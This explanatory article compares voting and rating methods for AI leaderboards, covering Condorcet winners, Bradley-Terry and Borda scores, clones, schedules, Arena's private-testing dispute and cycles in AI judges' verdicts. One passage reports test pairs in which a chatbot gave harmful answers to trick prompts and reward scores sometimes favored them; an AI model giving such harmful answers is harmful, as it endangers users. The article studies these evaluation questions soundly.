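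Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this average also shows which option is best for voters overall if the hidden differences affect every option in the same way, as independent random noise would. Otherwise it may not. In their simulation, each option has a number between 0 and 1. Every voter values an option below 0.8 at its number. If the number is 0.8 or higher, half the voters value the option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero.

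Each option's average value equals its number, so an option at 0.9 is worth more on average than one at 0.79. But the option at 0.9 wins only 50% of its comparisons, because half the voters reject it, while the one at 0.79 wins 89%. The fitted scores closely followed the win rates. A developer may accept that, but should not then treat the score as a measure of average benefit.

Choosing Condorcet's or Copeland's rule wouldn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot where most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A few users need the information badly, and the rest lose little by seeing it. With only two options, every majority rule leaves the grant out. They prove that no deterministic method can always use comparisons alone to rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited votes.

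Hidden context can also affect safety. The paper fitted scores to a set of preferences in which half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. It tested the scores on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, where the harmful answer came from a chatbot responding to a trick prompt. Scores trained only on harmlessness favored the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for scores trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for scores trained on both. However, the scores trained only on harmlessness were no better than guessing at identifying helpful answers.

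Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the pooled result to how Borda combines the labels. They did not try another voting rule on the same labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but it does show that one score can hide a conflict between two standards. They reduced the figure to 13.4% by estimating a range of possible scores for each answer and judging the answer by the low end of that range. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

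### When votes depart from the formula

The match with Borda depends on fitting by maximum likelihood. Another popular method uses a random walk among the models. From each model, the walker moves to a rival with a probability proportional to how often that rival beats it, and a model's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Fang and colleagues explain that this gives the correct Bradley-Terry strengths if the win rates follow the formula exactly. When they don't, the two methods can disagree about which model is first.

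Two methods called Bradley-Terry can put different models first, even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose each pair has 20 votes, A beats B by 17 to 3, and C beats both A and B by 12 to 8. A has 25 wins and C has 24, so maximum likelihood puts A first. The random walk spends 24/56 of its time on C, 23/56 on A and 9/56 on B, so it puts C first.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, studied how far votes must depart from the formula before Borda's order and the order from the walk can disagree, assuming that every pair of models has votes. They constructed win tables of increasing size in which the two orders disagree about a pair of models, while the typical departure from the formula shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. With four times as many models, a departure half as large can be enough for the orders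 to disagree.

The result shows only that some departures of this size change the order, and one can't use the bound to check a particular leaderboard because its constant is unspecified. The reversals also involve models with similar average win rates. In the construction, the gap between their summed win rates stays fixed as models are added, so the gap between their averages shrinks. But models at the top of a leaderboard are also closely matched, so the choice of method may affect first place even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits well overall.

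### A rating that puts the Condorcet winner first

Soft Condorcet Optimization, or SCO, is the rating method that Lanctot and colleagues designed to put a Condorcet winner first. Each model x gets a rating θ(x) between fixed limits, usually 0 and 100. Every vote for x over y then adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θ(x) − θ(y))/τ)),

where τ controls how gradually the penalty changes. The penalty is close to 0 if x has a much higher rating than y, 1/2 if their ratings are equal, and close to 1 if x has a much lower rating. The total is thus a smoothed count of the votes that the ranking gets wrong. In the five-vote example, the order that gets the fewest votes wrong is C, A, B.

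Bradley-Terry also penalizes wrong predictions, but its penalty has no upper limit. The penalty for a vote is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of that vote. It is 2.4 for a vote against a model with a 400-point lead and 4.6 for a vote against a model with an 800-point lead. This is why the two methods treat C differently. C lost twice to B, and under Bradley-Terry the penalty for those losses grows as C's rating rises above B's. Under SCO, the penalty for both losses together can never exceed 2, so the losses don't keep C's rating low.

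The theorem behind SCO has a short proof. Let c be the Condorcet winner and y any rival, and let q be the penalty for a single vote for c over y. A vote the other way costs 1 − q, so all the votes between them cost

N(y, c) + [N(c, y) − N(y, c)] × q.

The quantity in square brackets is c's margin over y, which is positive. Raising θ(c) makes q smaller and so reduces the penalty. This is true for every rival, and votes between other models don't involve θ(c). The total penalty is therefore lowest only when c has the highest rating allowed. Another model could share that rating if the limits were very close together, but a range of 0 to 100 is wide enough to prevent this in an example like this one.

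SCO's drawback is that its lowest penalty can be hard to find. Bradley-Terry's total penalty is shaped like a bowl, so a method that keeps moving downhill will reach the bottom. SCO's penalty has a more complicated shape, and the same method can get stuck. Lanctot and colleagues also tried a bowl-shaped alternative, the Fenchel-Young loss, which penalizes a model by how many places it is out of position. This was easier to minimize, but it put A first, as Elo does.

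The downhill method was tested on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive of elections, sports results and other preference data. With up to 500 candidates, it put the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of the cases that had one, depending on the number of candidates. With more than 500, the figure fell to 56%. The guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than in theory, although a leaderboard of Arena's size would have fewer than 500 candidates. An exact method exists, but it became unreliable with as few as five candidates.

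In another test, Lanctot and colleagues used sparse data, where fitted ratings ought to be most useful. They simulated four-player contests among 20 players with known skills and checked how well each method recovered the true order. One version of the simulation chose players at random, and the other tended to group players of similar skill, as gaming sites do. After only five contests, at least 85% of pairs had never met.

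Borda and maximal lotteries were among the worst methods, especially when players of similar skill met. SCO was the most accurate in both versions when at least 59% of pairs had never met. Elo, which here meant a Bradley-Terry fit to all the results at once, did about as well as SCO with random contests but worse with matched ones. Unlike a count of wins, a fitted rating can use indirect evidence. If P beat Q and Q beat R, there is some basis for rating P above R even if they never met.

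The simulation is a good argument for using fitted ratings on a leaderboard where many pairs of models have never been compared. But it gave every player a single true skill and only a little random variation, so there were no lasting cycles or groups of voters with different tastes. One rating per player should work best under those conditions. The simulation is therefore better evidence about missing data than about whether to put a Condorcet winner first.

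The Diplomacy games show the same distinction. On the test where Elo and Copeland each put an average of 8.34 of 21 pairs of players in the wrong order, SCO averaged 8.10 and its Fenchel-Young version 8.05. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of both versions, because they are the lowest points on curves that later rose, and Lanctot and colleagues measured them on the test games. The Fenchel-Young version was the more accurate of the two but does not always put a Condorcet winner first, so the improvement over Elo is not evidence that following Condorcet's principle improves predictions.

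## Can the schedule or the list of entrants change who is first?

Both the schedule and the list of entrants can change who is first under Borda and Bradley-Terry. An operator decides how often each pair of models meets and which models are on the leaderboard. In the five-vote example, either decision can move first place from A to C without changing any voter's opinion. C's position as Condorcet winner is harder to change because it depends only on C's own contests.

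### How often each pair meets

In the five-vote example, changing the schedule can change which model has the highest Bradley-Terry score, even if every win rate stays the same. If the operator compares A with C k times as often as the other pairs, A has 5 + 2k wins and C has 3 + 3k. Both models face the same schedule, with five votes against B and 5k against each other, so the one with more wins has the higher score. A leads when k is below 2, and C leads when k is above 2. If k is 4, C leads by 15 wins to 13.

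The extra votes give more weight to the one contest that A loses. This affects the scores only because the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If they did, every schedule that links all the models would give the same scores, given enough votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that when the formula is wrong, different schedules can produce different rankings even with unlimited votes.

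Operators have good reasons to use uneven schedules. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. Under that rule, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up next as a pair with 400 votes and equally variable results. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also allows extra battles for new and leading models, partly to improve users' experience. Drawing leading models more often would raise k in the five-vote example, where A and C are the top two.

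### Weighting the votes

The inverse weights in Chiang and colleagues' paper undo this effect. When k is 4, each vote between A and C counts a quarter as much as a vote on another pair. C's 12–8 win over A then counts as 3–2, the totals go back to 7 for A and 6 for C, and A is first again. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) applies the same kind of weights to Arena's votes.

Weighting can make the scores less precise, because a few votes on rare pairs may carry much of the weight. Suppose an operator has 100 votes, with 90 between A and C and five on each of the other pairs. One vote involving B then counts as much as 18 votes between A and C. If votes on every pair are equally noisy, the variance of A's lead over C in average win rate is proportional to

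1/q(A, B) + 1/q(B, C) + 4/q(A, C),

where q is a pair's share of the votes. The last term has a 4 because a vote between A and C raises one model's average and lowers the other's. An equal schedule gives 18 and the lopsided one gives about 44, so the operator would need roughly two and a half times as many votes for the same precision. Some unevenness helps, however. Comparing A with C twice as often as the other pairs gives 16, which is better than an equal schedule.

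Arena reported that the improved weighting scheme it announced in July 2025 widened its confidence intervals, and it expected more ties between models as a result. Anyone can examine the calculation because the company has published its ranking code, including the weights, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

In its April policy, Arena goes further and promises unbiased scores however it sets the sampling probabilities. That promise is too strong, because weighting the votes can't make up for ones that don't exist. Chiang and colleagues' method requires every pair to have some chance of being drawn, but a retired model can't be paired with one released after its retirement. For such pairs, the scores still depend on the Bradley-Terry formula being about right.

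Sargent and colleagues propose using an AI judge to recover some of the lost precision. The judge predicts people's preferences on a large pool of prompts, and the weighted human votes correct the judge's errors. In simulations, this cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But they prove that unless the judge is perfect, the operator must keep drawing every pair at random some of the time.

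Equal weighting is also a choice of what to measure. Someone who thinks C should win might prefer the unweighted result with a large k, since it gives more influence to the direct contest between the two leading models. But first place would then depend on a sampling policy that the operator may have chosen for other reasons, such as keeping users happy.

### One baseline for every model

The most uneven schedule compares every model with a single baseline and never compares the others with each other. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that use AI judges, work this way because it takes fewer pairings. With 22 models, one of them the baseline, it takes 21 pairings, whereas comparing every pair takes 231.

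In the five-vote example, the choice of baseline determines which model is first. A Bradley-Terry fit to votes against a baseline ranks each model by its win rate against that baseline, with the baseline itself at 50%. With B as the baseline, A is first because it beats B every time, while C beats B only 60% of the time. With A as the baseline, C is first because it beats A 60% of the time. C is also first when it is the baseline, because it beats A and B 60% of the time each. Weighting the votes can't remove this disagreement, because each schedule leaves out one of the three pairs.

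*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the choice of baseline matters in practice. Five AI judges compared all pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The paper then measures how closely the ranking from each possible baseline matches a Bradley-Terry ranking from all the pairs.

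With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, meaning that only five of the 231 pairs were in a different order. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the test, with a correlation of 0.818, or 21 pairs in a different order. It was also the worst baseline for matching Arena's human ranking, with a correlation of 0.324, compared with 0.581 for the best baseline.

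A very strong baseline wastes comparisons. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help distinguish the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, with o3 as the baseline, it would take 1,372 prompts to tell apart two models when one wins 55% of the informative comparisons. That is almost twice as many prompts as the benchmark has. They recommend a mid-ranked baseline when a leaderboard can't avoid using one. Their evidence supports this for approximating the all-pairs Bradley-Terry order, but it doesn't establish that a mid-ranked baseline is good at finding a Condorcet winner.

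### Adding and removing models

Even when every pair of models is compared equally often, the list of entrants can change who is first. Removing B from the five-vote example leaves only the five votes between A and C. C wins them 3–2, so it ranks first under both Borda and Bradley-Terry.

Adding models can have the same effect. Suppose every pair gets five votes and a developer enters exact copies of A. Each copy gets the same results as A against B and C, and A and its copies split the votes evenly among themselves. Every extra copy then gives A two and a half more wins and C three more. The table shows the result of several changes to the list, again with five votes on every pair.

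| Change to the list | Wins for A | Wins for C | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | A |
| Remove B | 2 | 3 | C |
| Add one clone of B | 12 | 9 | A |
| Add two clones of A | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| Add three clones of A | 14.5 | 15 | C |
| Add three clones of C | 13 | 13.5 | C |

Adding clones of B helps A, which beats B by a larger margin than C does, but adding clones of A hurts A because C beats each of them. A's developer could therefore lose first place by releasing more copies of A, while C's developer could gain it by releasing more copies of C.

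C remains the Condorcet winner through the first five rows. In the last row, the copies of C tie with each other but still beat A and B, so they share first place under Copeland's rule. In general, removing a losing model can't unseat a Condorcet winner, and a new model can do so only by beating or tying it. This is a strong practical argument for Condorcet's principle, since under it the operator's choice of old models can't determine which leading model comes first.

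Clones can also distort the predicted gap between two models without changing their order. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) gave an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Even with a single B, Elo's best fit predicts that A will beat C only about 78% of the time, so clones aren't the only source of error. But each extra copy of B gives more weight to the narrow results involving B. With ten copies the prediction falls to 63%, and with unlimited copies it would fall to 57%, which is what one would infer from the results against B alone.

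### What the rules can ignore

Many people feel that B should not affect whether A ranks above C. The formal version is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two options to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. Borda and Bradley-Terry fail this requirement, because removing B reverses the order of A and C.

Suppose a rule turns any set of voters' rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking, and puts x above y whenever every voter does. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that such a rule can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's preferences always prevail. Ranking each pair by majority doesn't avoid this problem, because the majorities can form a cycle, which isn't a ranking. A rule based on the win table can't be a dictatorship, because the table doesn't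 record who cast each vote. Any such rule that respects unanimous preferences must therefore sometimes let a third model affect the order of two others.

Full independence may not be desirable for a leaderboard, because it would rule out indirect evidence, which is the only evidence available for two models that have never been compared directly.

Clone independence is a weaker requirement, because it covers only copies and near-copies. According to Lanctot and colleagues, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all fail it. For example, if P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each has 1 point under Copeland. If someone adds a clone of Q that ties with Q, P rises to 2 points, the two copies of Q have 1.5 each and R stays at 1. P now wins alone because it beats both copies of Q.

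Three of the rules that Lanctot and colleagues compared protect against clones: ranked pairs, Schulze's method and maximal lotteries. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method also choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, and maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's theorem by returning probabilities instead of a ranking. Arena's current formula does not protect against clones, so an operator who wants that protection would need a different rule.

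Some researchers want ratings to ignore repeated prompts as well as repeated models. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that voting rules protect only against repeated models, which isn't enough for an Arena-style leaderboard. Lanctot and colleagues disagree, because an evaluator who ignores repeated tasks cannot give an important task more weight. Which side is right depends on why the prompts repeat. A thousand people asking for help with a cover letter are good evidence of what users want, but a thousand copies of a popular trick question probably aren't. Arena takes a middle course by limiting how many votes it keeps on its most common prompts. This filter, in place since July 2025, removes about 10% of all votes.

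### Clones as lottery tickets

Adding one more clone to Arena's list of 427 models changes each model's average win rate very little, and chance variation in the results is a bigger concern. If two models' win rates against the clone differ by ten percentage points, adding it changes the gap between their averages by about 0.02 percentage points, equivalent to a fraction of a point on Arena's scale.

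Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that submitting clones, or copies of a model, can help a developer even when every voter follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Each copy gets its own random sample of votes, so a developer with several copies has several chances of a lucky score. The copies also change the competition every model faces, which can help or hurt the developer, but this effect shrinks as the number of votes per pair grows. Cloning is worthwhile when a model has a real chance of coming first but isn't certain to. In simulations based on Arena's data, some models rose substantially with only one or a few clones.

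Hays and colleagues propose making each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes put a developer's second choice above its first, both get the lower of the two scores. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model and ranks one first. If that copy scores 1500 and the other scores 1510 by chance, both receive 1500, so the developer gains nothing from the second copy. Hays and colleagues prove that under this system a developer can gain little by doing anything other than submitting each distinct model once. The method also makes the ranking more accurate if developers know which of their models are better and report it honestly.

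### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

A 2025 dispute over private testing involved several of these problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies tested several unreleased models on Arena at once and published only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private models from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. If a developer keeps the best of many scores, that score is too high on average, because some of the variation is luck.

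The main disagreement was over how much testing several variants inflates a model's score. Singh and colleagues' summary of their simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while their fuller description gives about 50 points from 20 variants. They also ran an experiment on Arena itself, in which two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

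Arena, then called LMArena, rejected the larger estimates. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which would fade as new votes arrived. The company's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers did not separate luck from real differences in quality, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

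Arena's estimate of the effect of luck is plausible. A confidence interval of ±10 points implies a standard error of about 5, and the best of 50 independent scores with that error would be about 11 points too high on average. The gap between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B is also unsurprising. Their intervals were about ±21 points, and identical models with intervals that wide would differ by about 12 points on average.

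But 11 points is more than the gap at the top of the leaderboard in late November 2026, when Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by only seven. Arena's argument about real quality is also limited, because a developer may be selecting for what Arena's voters like. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference.

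Singh and colleagues also found that Arena sampled models very unevenly. At their peaks, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2% of all Arena data, and OpenAI's 20.4%. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

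Inverse weights can correct the scores for uneven sampling, but a company still keeps the prompts it has collected. To test whether such data are useful, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time on an earlier version of Arena-Hard, while the copy trained with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment didn't measure a gain on the human leaderboard. The result is still reasonable evidence that Arena's prompts help a developer train for Arena-like questions.

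The third complaint was about removals. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped sampling 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 87.8% of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 80% of proprietary ones.

To show why this could matter, they simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but 20% on the second. When D left before the change, its old losses stayed in the record and it had no chance to offset them. As a result, B and C ranked too high, and A and D too low. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation can't show how often this happens on Arena, but it identifies a problem that weighting can't solve, because there are no votes on how D would have done on the new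 tasks.

Arena has since confirmed that it still uses votes involving models it no longer displays, because they help to estimate the strengths of the others. In the five-vote example, hiding B but keeping its votes would leave A first, while deleting those votes would put C first. Readers of the shorter list would see A above C but could not tell from the list that this order depends on votes involving B.

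Arena changed some of its practices after the dispute. It introduced the new weights in July 2025, and in September it began marking scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrived after release. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But it did not adopt two of Singh and colleagues' main proposals, which were to publish every private score and to limit each provider to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena's April 2026 policy lets providers test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and withdraw an unreleased model before testing is complete.

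## Who wins when the majorities form a cycle?

In the five-vote example, C beat every rival, so there was still a case for ranking it first after the schedule or the list of entrants changed. When the majorities form a cycle, no model beats every rival, and even the rules built on Condorcet's principle need another way to choose a winner.

Suppose P beats Q with 60% of the votes, Q beats R with 55%, and R beats P with 90%. Every pair has the same number of votes.

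| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Condorcet | No winner |
| Copeland | P, Q and R tie with 1 point each |
| Borda | R (1.35), Q (0.95), P (0.70) |
| Bradley-Terry | R, Q, P |
| Ranked pairs | R, P, Q |
| Kemeny | R, P, Q |
| Maximal lottery | Q with probability 8/11, R with 2/11, P with 1/11 |

A model's Borda score here is the sum of its win rates, so R scores 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35. R comes first because of its 0.90 win rate against P, although most voters prefer Q to R. Bradley-Terry gives the same order, as it always does when the votes are balanced, and puts R 97 points above Q and 158 above P. Those scores predict that R beats Q and Q beats P, but majorities preferred Q to R and P to Q. This ranking therefore contradicts two majorities, although any ranking of these models must contradict at least one.

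### Overruling the smallest majority

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It first accepts R's win over P, which has a margin of 80 percentage points, and then P's win over Q, which has a margin of 20. These put R above P and P above Q, so the rule skips Q's win over R, which has a margin of 10 and would complete a cycle.

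Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most votes, which is also the most likely true ranking under Condorcet's assumptions about voters' mistakes. With 100 votes per pair, the ranking R, P, Q agrees with 195 of the 300 votes. Q, R, P is next with 185, and Borda's order of R, Q, P gets 175.

With only three models, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs both drop the smallest majority in the cycle. With more models they can disagree, because Kemeny's rule may discard one large majority to keep several smaller ones. Kemeny's rule is also much harder to compute. According to Lanctot and colleagues, the computation it requires grows with the number of possible rankings, which is already 3.6 million for ten models. The computation for ranked pairs grows with the cube of the number of models, so it is practical for a leaderboard of Arena's size.

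Every choice here overrules a majority. The case for R is that choosing it overrules the smallest one, the 55% who prefer Q to R. Choosing Q would overrule the 60% who prefer P to Q, and choosing P would overrule the 90% who prefer R to P. If the votes are noisy, the smallest majority is also the one most likely to be a mistake. A supporter of Q can reply that with enough votes, a 55% majority is not a mistake, and the rule has overruled what most people said about Q and R.

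### Choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of winning, which avoids overruling anyone outright. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a game. Two players each name a model without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose model wins the head-to-head vote scores points equal to the margin of victory.

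Always naming R is a bad plan, because an opponent who notices will name Q and gain 10 points each time. Always naming Q loses 20 points to P, and always naming P loses 80 to R. A player can avoid losing on average only by mixing the three. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of naming P, Q and R. Against an opponent who names P, the player loses 20 with Q and gains 80 with R. Against an opponent who names Q, the player gains 20 with P and loses 10 with R. The player breaks even against both if

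80r − 20q = 0 and 20p − 10r = 0.

So q is four times r, and r is twice p. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 1/11 for P, 8/11 for Q and 2/11 for R. These probabilities also break even against R. In any cycle of three models, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

Q gets most of the probability because only P beats Q, and P loses to R so badly that a small chance of meeting R cancels P's gains against Q. R's losses are harder to offset. Only Q beats R, and only P beats Q, so a player who mostly named R would also need to name P fairly often, and P does terribly if the opponent names R.

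Khalaf and colleagues show that a model drawn from a maximal lottery wins at least half of its votes, on average, against any rival or mixture of rivals. In this example it wins exactly half against each. Always picking R would win 45% of votes against Q and 90% against P. Compared with that, the lottery raises the worst case from 45% to 50% but lowers the win rate against P from 90% to 50%. That may suit a developer whose competitors will advertise whichever comparison makes its model look worst, but someone who expects to face P and Q equally often would do better with R.

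### What the lottery guarantees

Of the nine voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues compared, only maximal lotteries were Condorcet consistent, population consistent and clone independent. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets a probability of 1. Clones of a model split the original model's probability with it, and the other models keep theirs. In the cycle above, adding five copies of Q would put P first under Borda, with 3.70 to R's 3.60. Under the lottery, Q and its copies would share 8/11, and P and R would keep their probabilities.

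Population consistency has a slightly different meaning for lotteries. If the same lottery is maximal for two groups of voters, it is also maximal for the combined group, because a lottery that is unbeaten in both groups stays unbeaten when their margins are added. This is compatible with Condorcet consistency, but it is weaker than one might expect. In the earlier nine-voter example, the first group's cycle gives P, Q and R a probability of a third each, and the second group gives Q a probability of 1. The two groups have no maximal lottery in common, so the property doesn't apply. When they vote together, P wins for certain, although Q had a chance in the first group and was sure to win in the second.

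The lottery doesn't name a single winner. A company that needs one model could draw at random, but it would find it hard to justify using P if the draw picked it. Khalaf and colleagues suggest treating every model with a positive probability as part of a top tier, then choosing among them by cost or another practical concern. Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking of tiers by removing the top tier, running the lottery again on the remaining models, and repeating. Neither approach helps separate P, Q and R, which are all in the same tier. Q's probability of 8/11 comes from a game about margins and doesn't measure how certain the votes are, so it shouldn't be read as a 73% chance that Q is the best model.

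More seriously, tiny changes in the votes can change the probabilities greatly. If Q beat R by a single vote out of thousands and the other results stayed the same, Q's probability would be about 80%. If R won by a single vote instead, R would be the Condorcet winner and Q's probability would drop to zero. A model can also lose probability by winning more votes. If R won every vote against P instead of 90%, its own probability would fall from 18% to 15%, because a larger defeat for P, which beats Q, raises Q's probability. An operator who used the lottery would need to report how much the probabilities vary when the votes are resampled. Khalaf and colleagues also propose a version that is less sensitive to the mix of voters.

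### Cycles among metrics

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in HELM MMLU, which records the accuracy, speed and answer length of 23 language models on MMLU's 57 subjects. They treated each metric as a voter that ranks the models. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

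They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but their search gave cycles many chances to appear. For each subject, they tried every combination of three metrics from a list of six with every combination of three models that had complete data, which gives up to 30,800 combinations if 22 models qualify. A single cycle was enough for the subject to count. Tiny differences also decided some of the votes. GPT-3.5's answers in formal logic were shorter than GPT-4's by an average of 0.17 bytes, a fraction of a character, and this counted as much as GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy.

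A second analysis, which fixed the models and metrics in advance, is a better guide to how often cycles prevent a consistent ranking. Across 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, the majorities formed a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The rate depended heavily on the metrics. Three measures of accuracy produced no cycles, which is unsurprising because they differ only in details such as how they treat extra text around an answer. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, 19% of cases had no consistent ranking.

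A cycle may not affect first place. Gordienko and colleagues compared models on accuracy, time and length. In 3,965 of 4,731 cases they found a Condorcet winner, meaning a model that beat every other, and the remaining 16% had none. A separate test compared seven machine-learning methods on 80 OpenML datasets, using accuracy and two measures of running time. In that test, 40 datasets had no consistent majority ranking, but only 19 had no Condorcet winner.

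Borda's rule would have avoided the cycles, but it lets other entrants change which of two models ranks higher. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject and added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, the addition reversed the order of at least two of the original 15.

### When cycles can't happen

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues describe three conditions on the rankings under which simple majority comparisons always give a consistent order and under which a third model never affects how two others compare. The voters here are metrics, and the first two conditions require an odd number of them.

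- **Single-peaked:** The models can be placed along a line so that each metric has a favorite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The favorite of the middle metric then beats every rival. In the subject of human aging, one version of GPT-4 sat between a more accurate version and a faster GPT-3.5, and beat each of them on two metrics out of three.
- **Group-separable:** Any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks the whole of one group above the whole of the other. The metrics may disagree about which group is better.
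- **Distance-restricted:** No two metrics disagree about the order of more than one pair of models.

At least one of these conditions held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics. But a majority ranking can be consistent without them. On OpenML, 40 of the 80 datasets had a consistent majority ranking, but only four met any of the conditions. The conditions help explain why cycles are often absent, but an operator who already has the win table can check it for cycles directly.

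If there is no Condorcet winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it, then choosing from that group based on the application's needs. This gave a shorter list for 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets without a Condorcet winner. It also makes the choice explicit instead of leaving it to a formula.

### Cycles that disappear with more data

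The evidence above comes from metrics, whose rankings can conflict for lasting reasons. A cycle can also arise by chance when there are too few results. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models that played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers trying to identify them. Whenever one model got a better result than another in the same game, the analysis counted that as a vote for the first model over the second.

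The full data had no cycles. Elo, Copeland and ranked pairs all gave the same order, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also drew random samples of 1,000 games and found an average of 2.048 cycles per sample. In samples as large as the full dataset, the average fell to 0.047. The cycles in the smaller samples most likely appeared because some models were too close to separate with 1,000 games, though they could be mistaken for a real rock-paper-scissors relationship.

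The cycles don't seem to have put first place in doubt. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat all seven rivals throughout the 95% interval for its Copeland score, while the intervals for second-placed Gemini 3 Flash Preview and third-placed GPT-5.2 overlapped. This is reassuring about Werewolf, but it doesn't show that cycles on preference leaderboards are also noise, since winning a game is a much clearer standard than writing the better answer.

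### Do AI judges go in circles?

An AI judge's verdicts on three answers to one prompt can also form a cycle. If each verdict were a coin toss, a cycle would occur a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on three models were inconsistent with one another, using prompts from AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on between 4% and 8.5% of prompts, and most often when all three models were similar in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23%, not much lower than coin tosses would produce. Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Xu and colleagues reduced this bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

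These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, and they found no cycles among 20 models. A few cycles appeared when they had it judge each pair only once, in a random order. A judge can therefore be inconsistent about individual prompts and still produce a clear Condorcet winner.

In later studies, the rate of cycles depends heavily on the judge and the task. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which used long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama-4 and 15.3% with Gemini-2.5. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, and found cycles in at most 1.7% of the remaining trios. That figure probably understates how often the judges produce cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026)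 notes that position bias and cycles are both concentrated among pairs of similar quality, so discarding verdicts that depend on position also discards many of the pairs most likely to form cycles.

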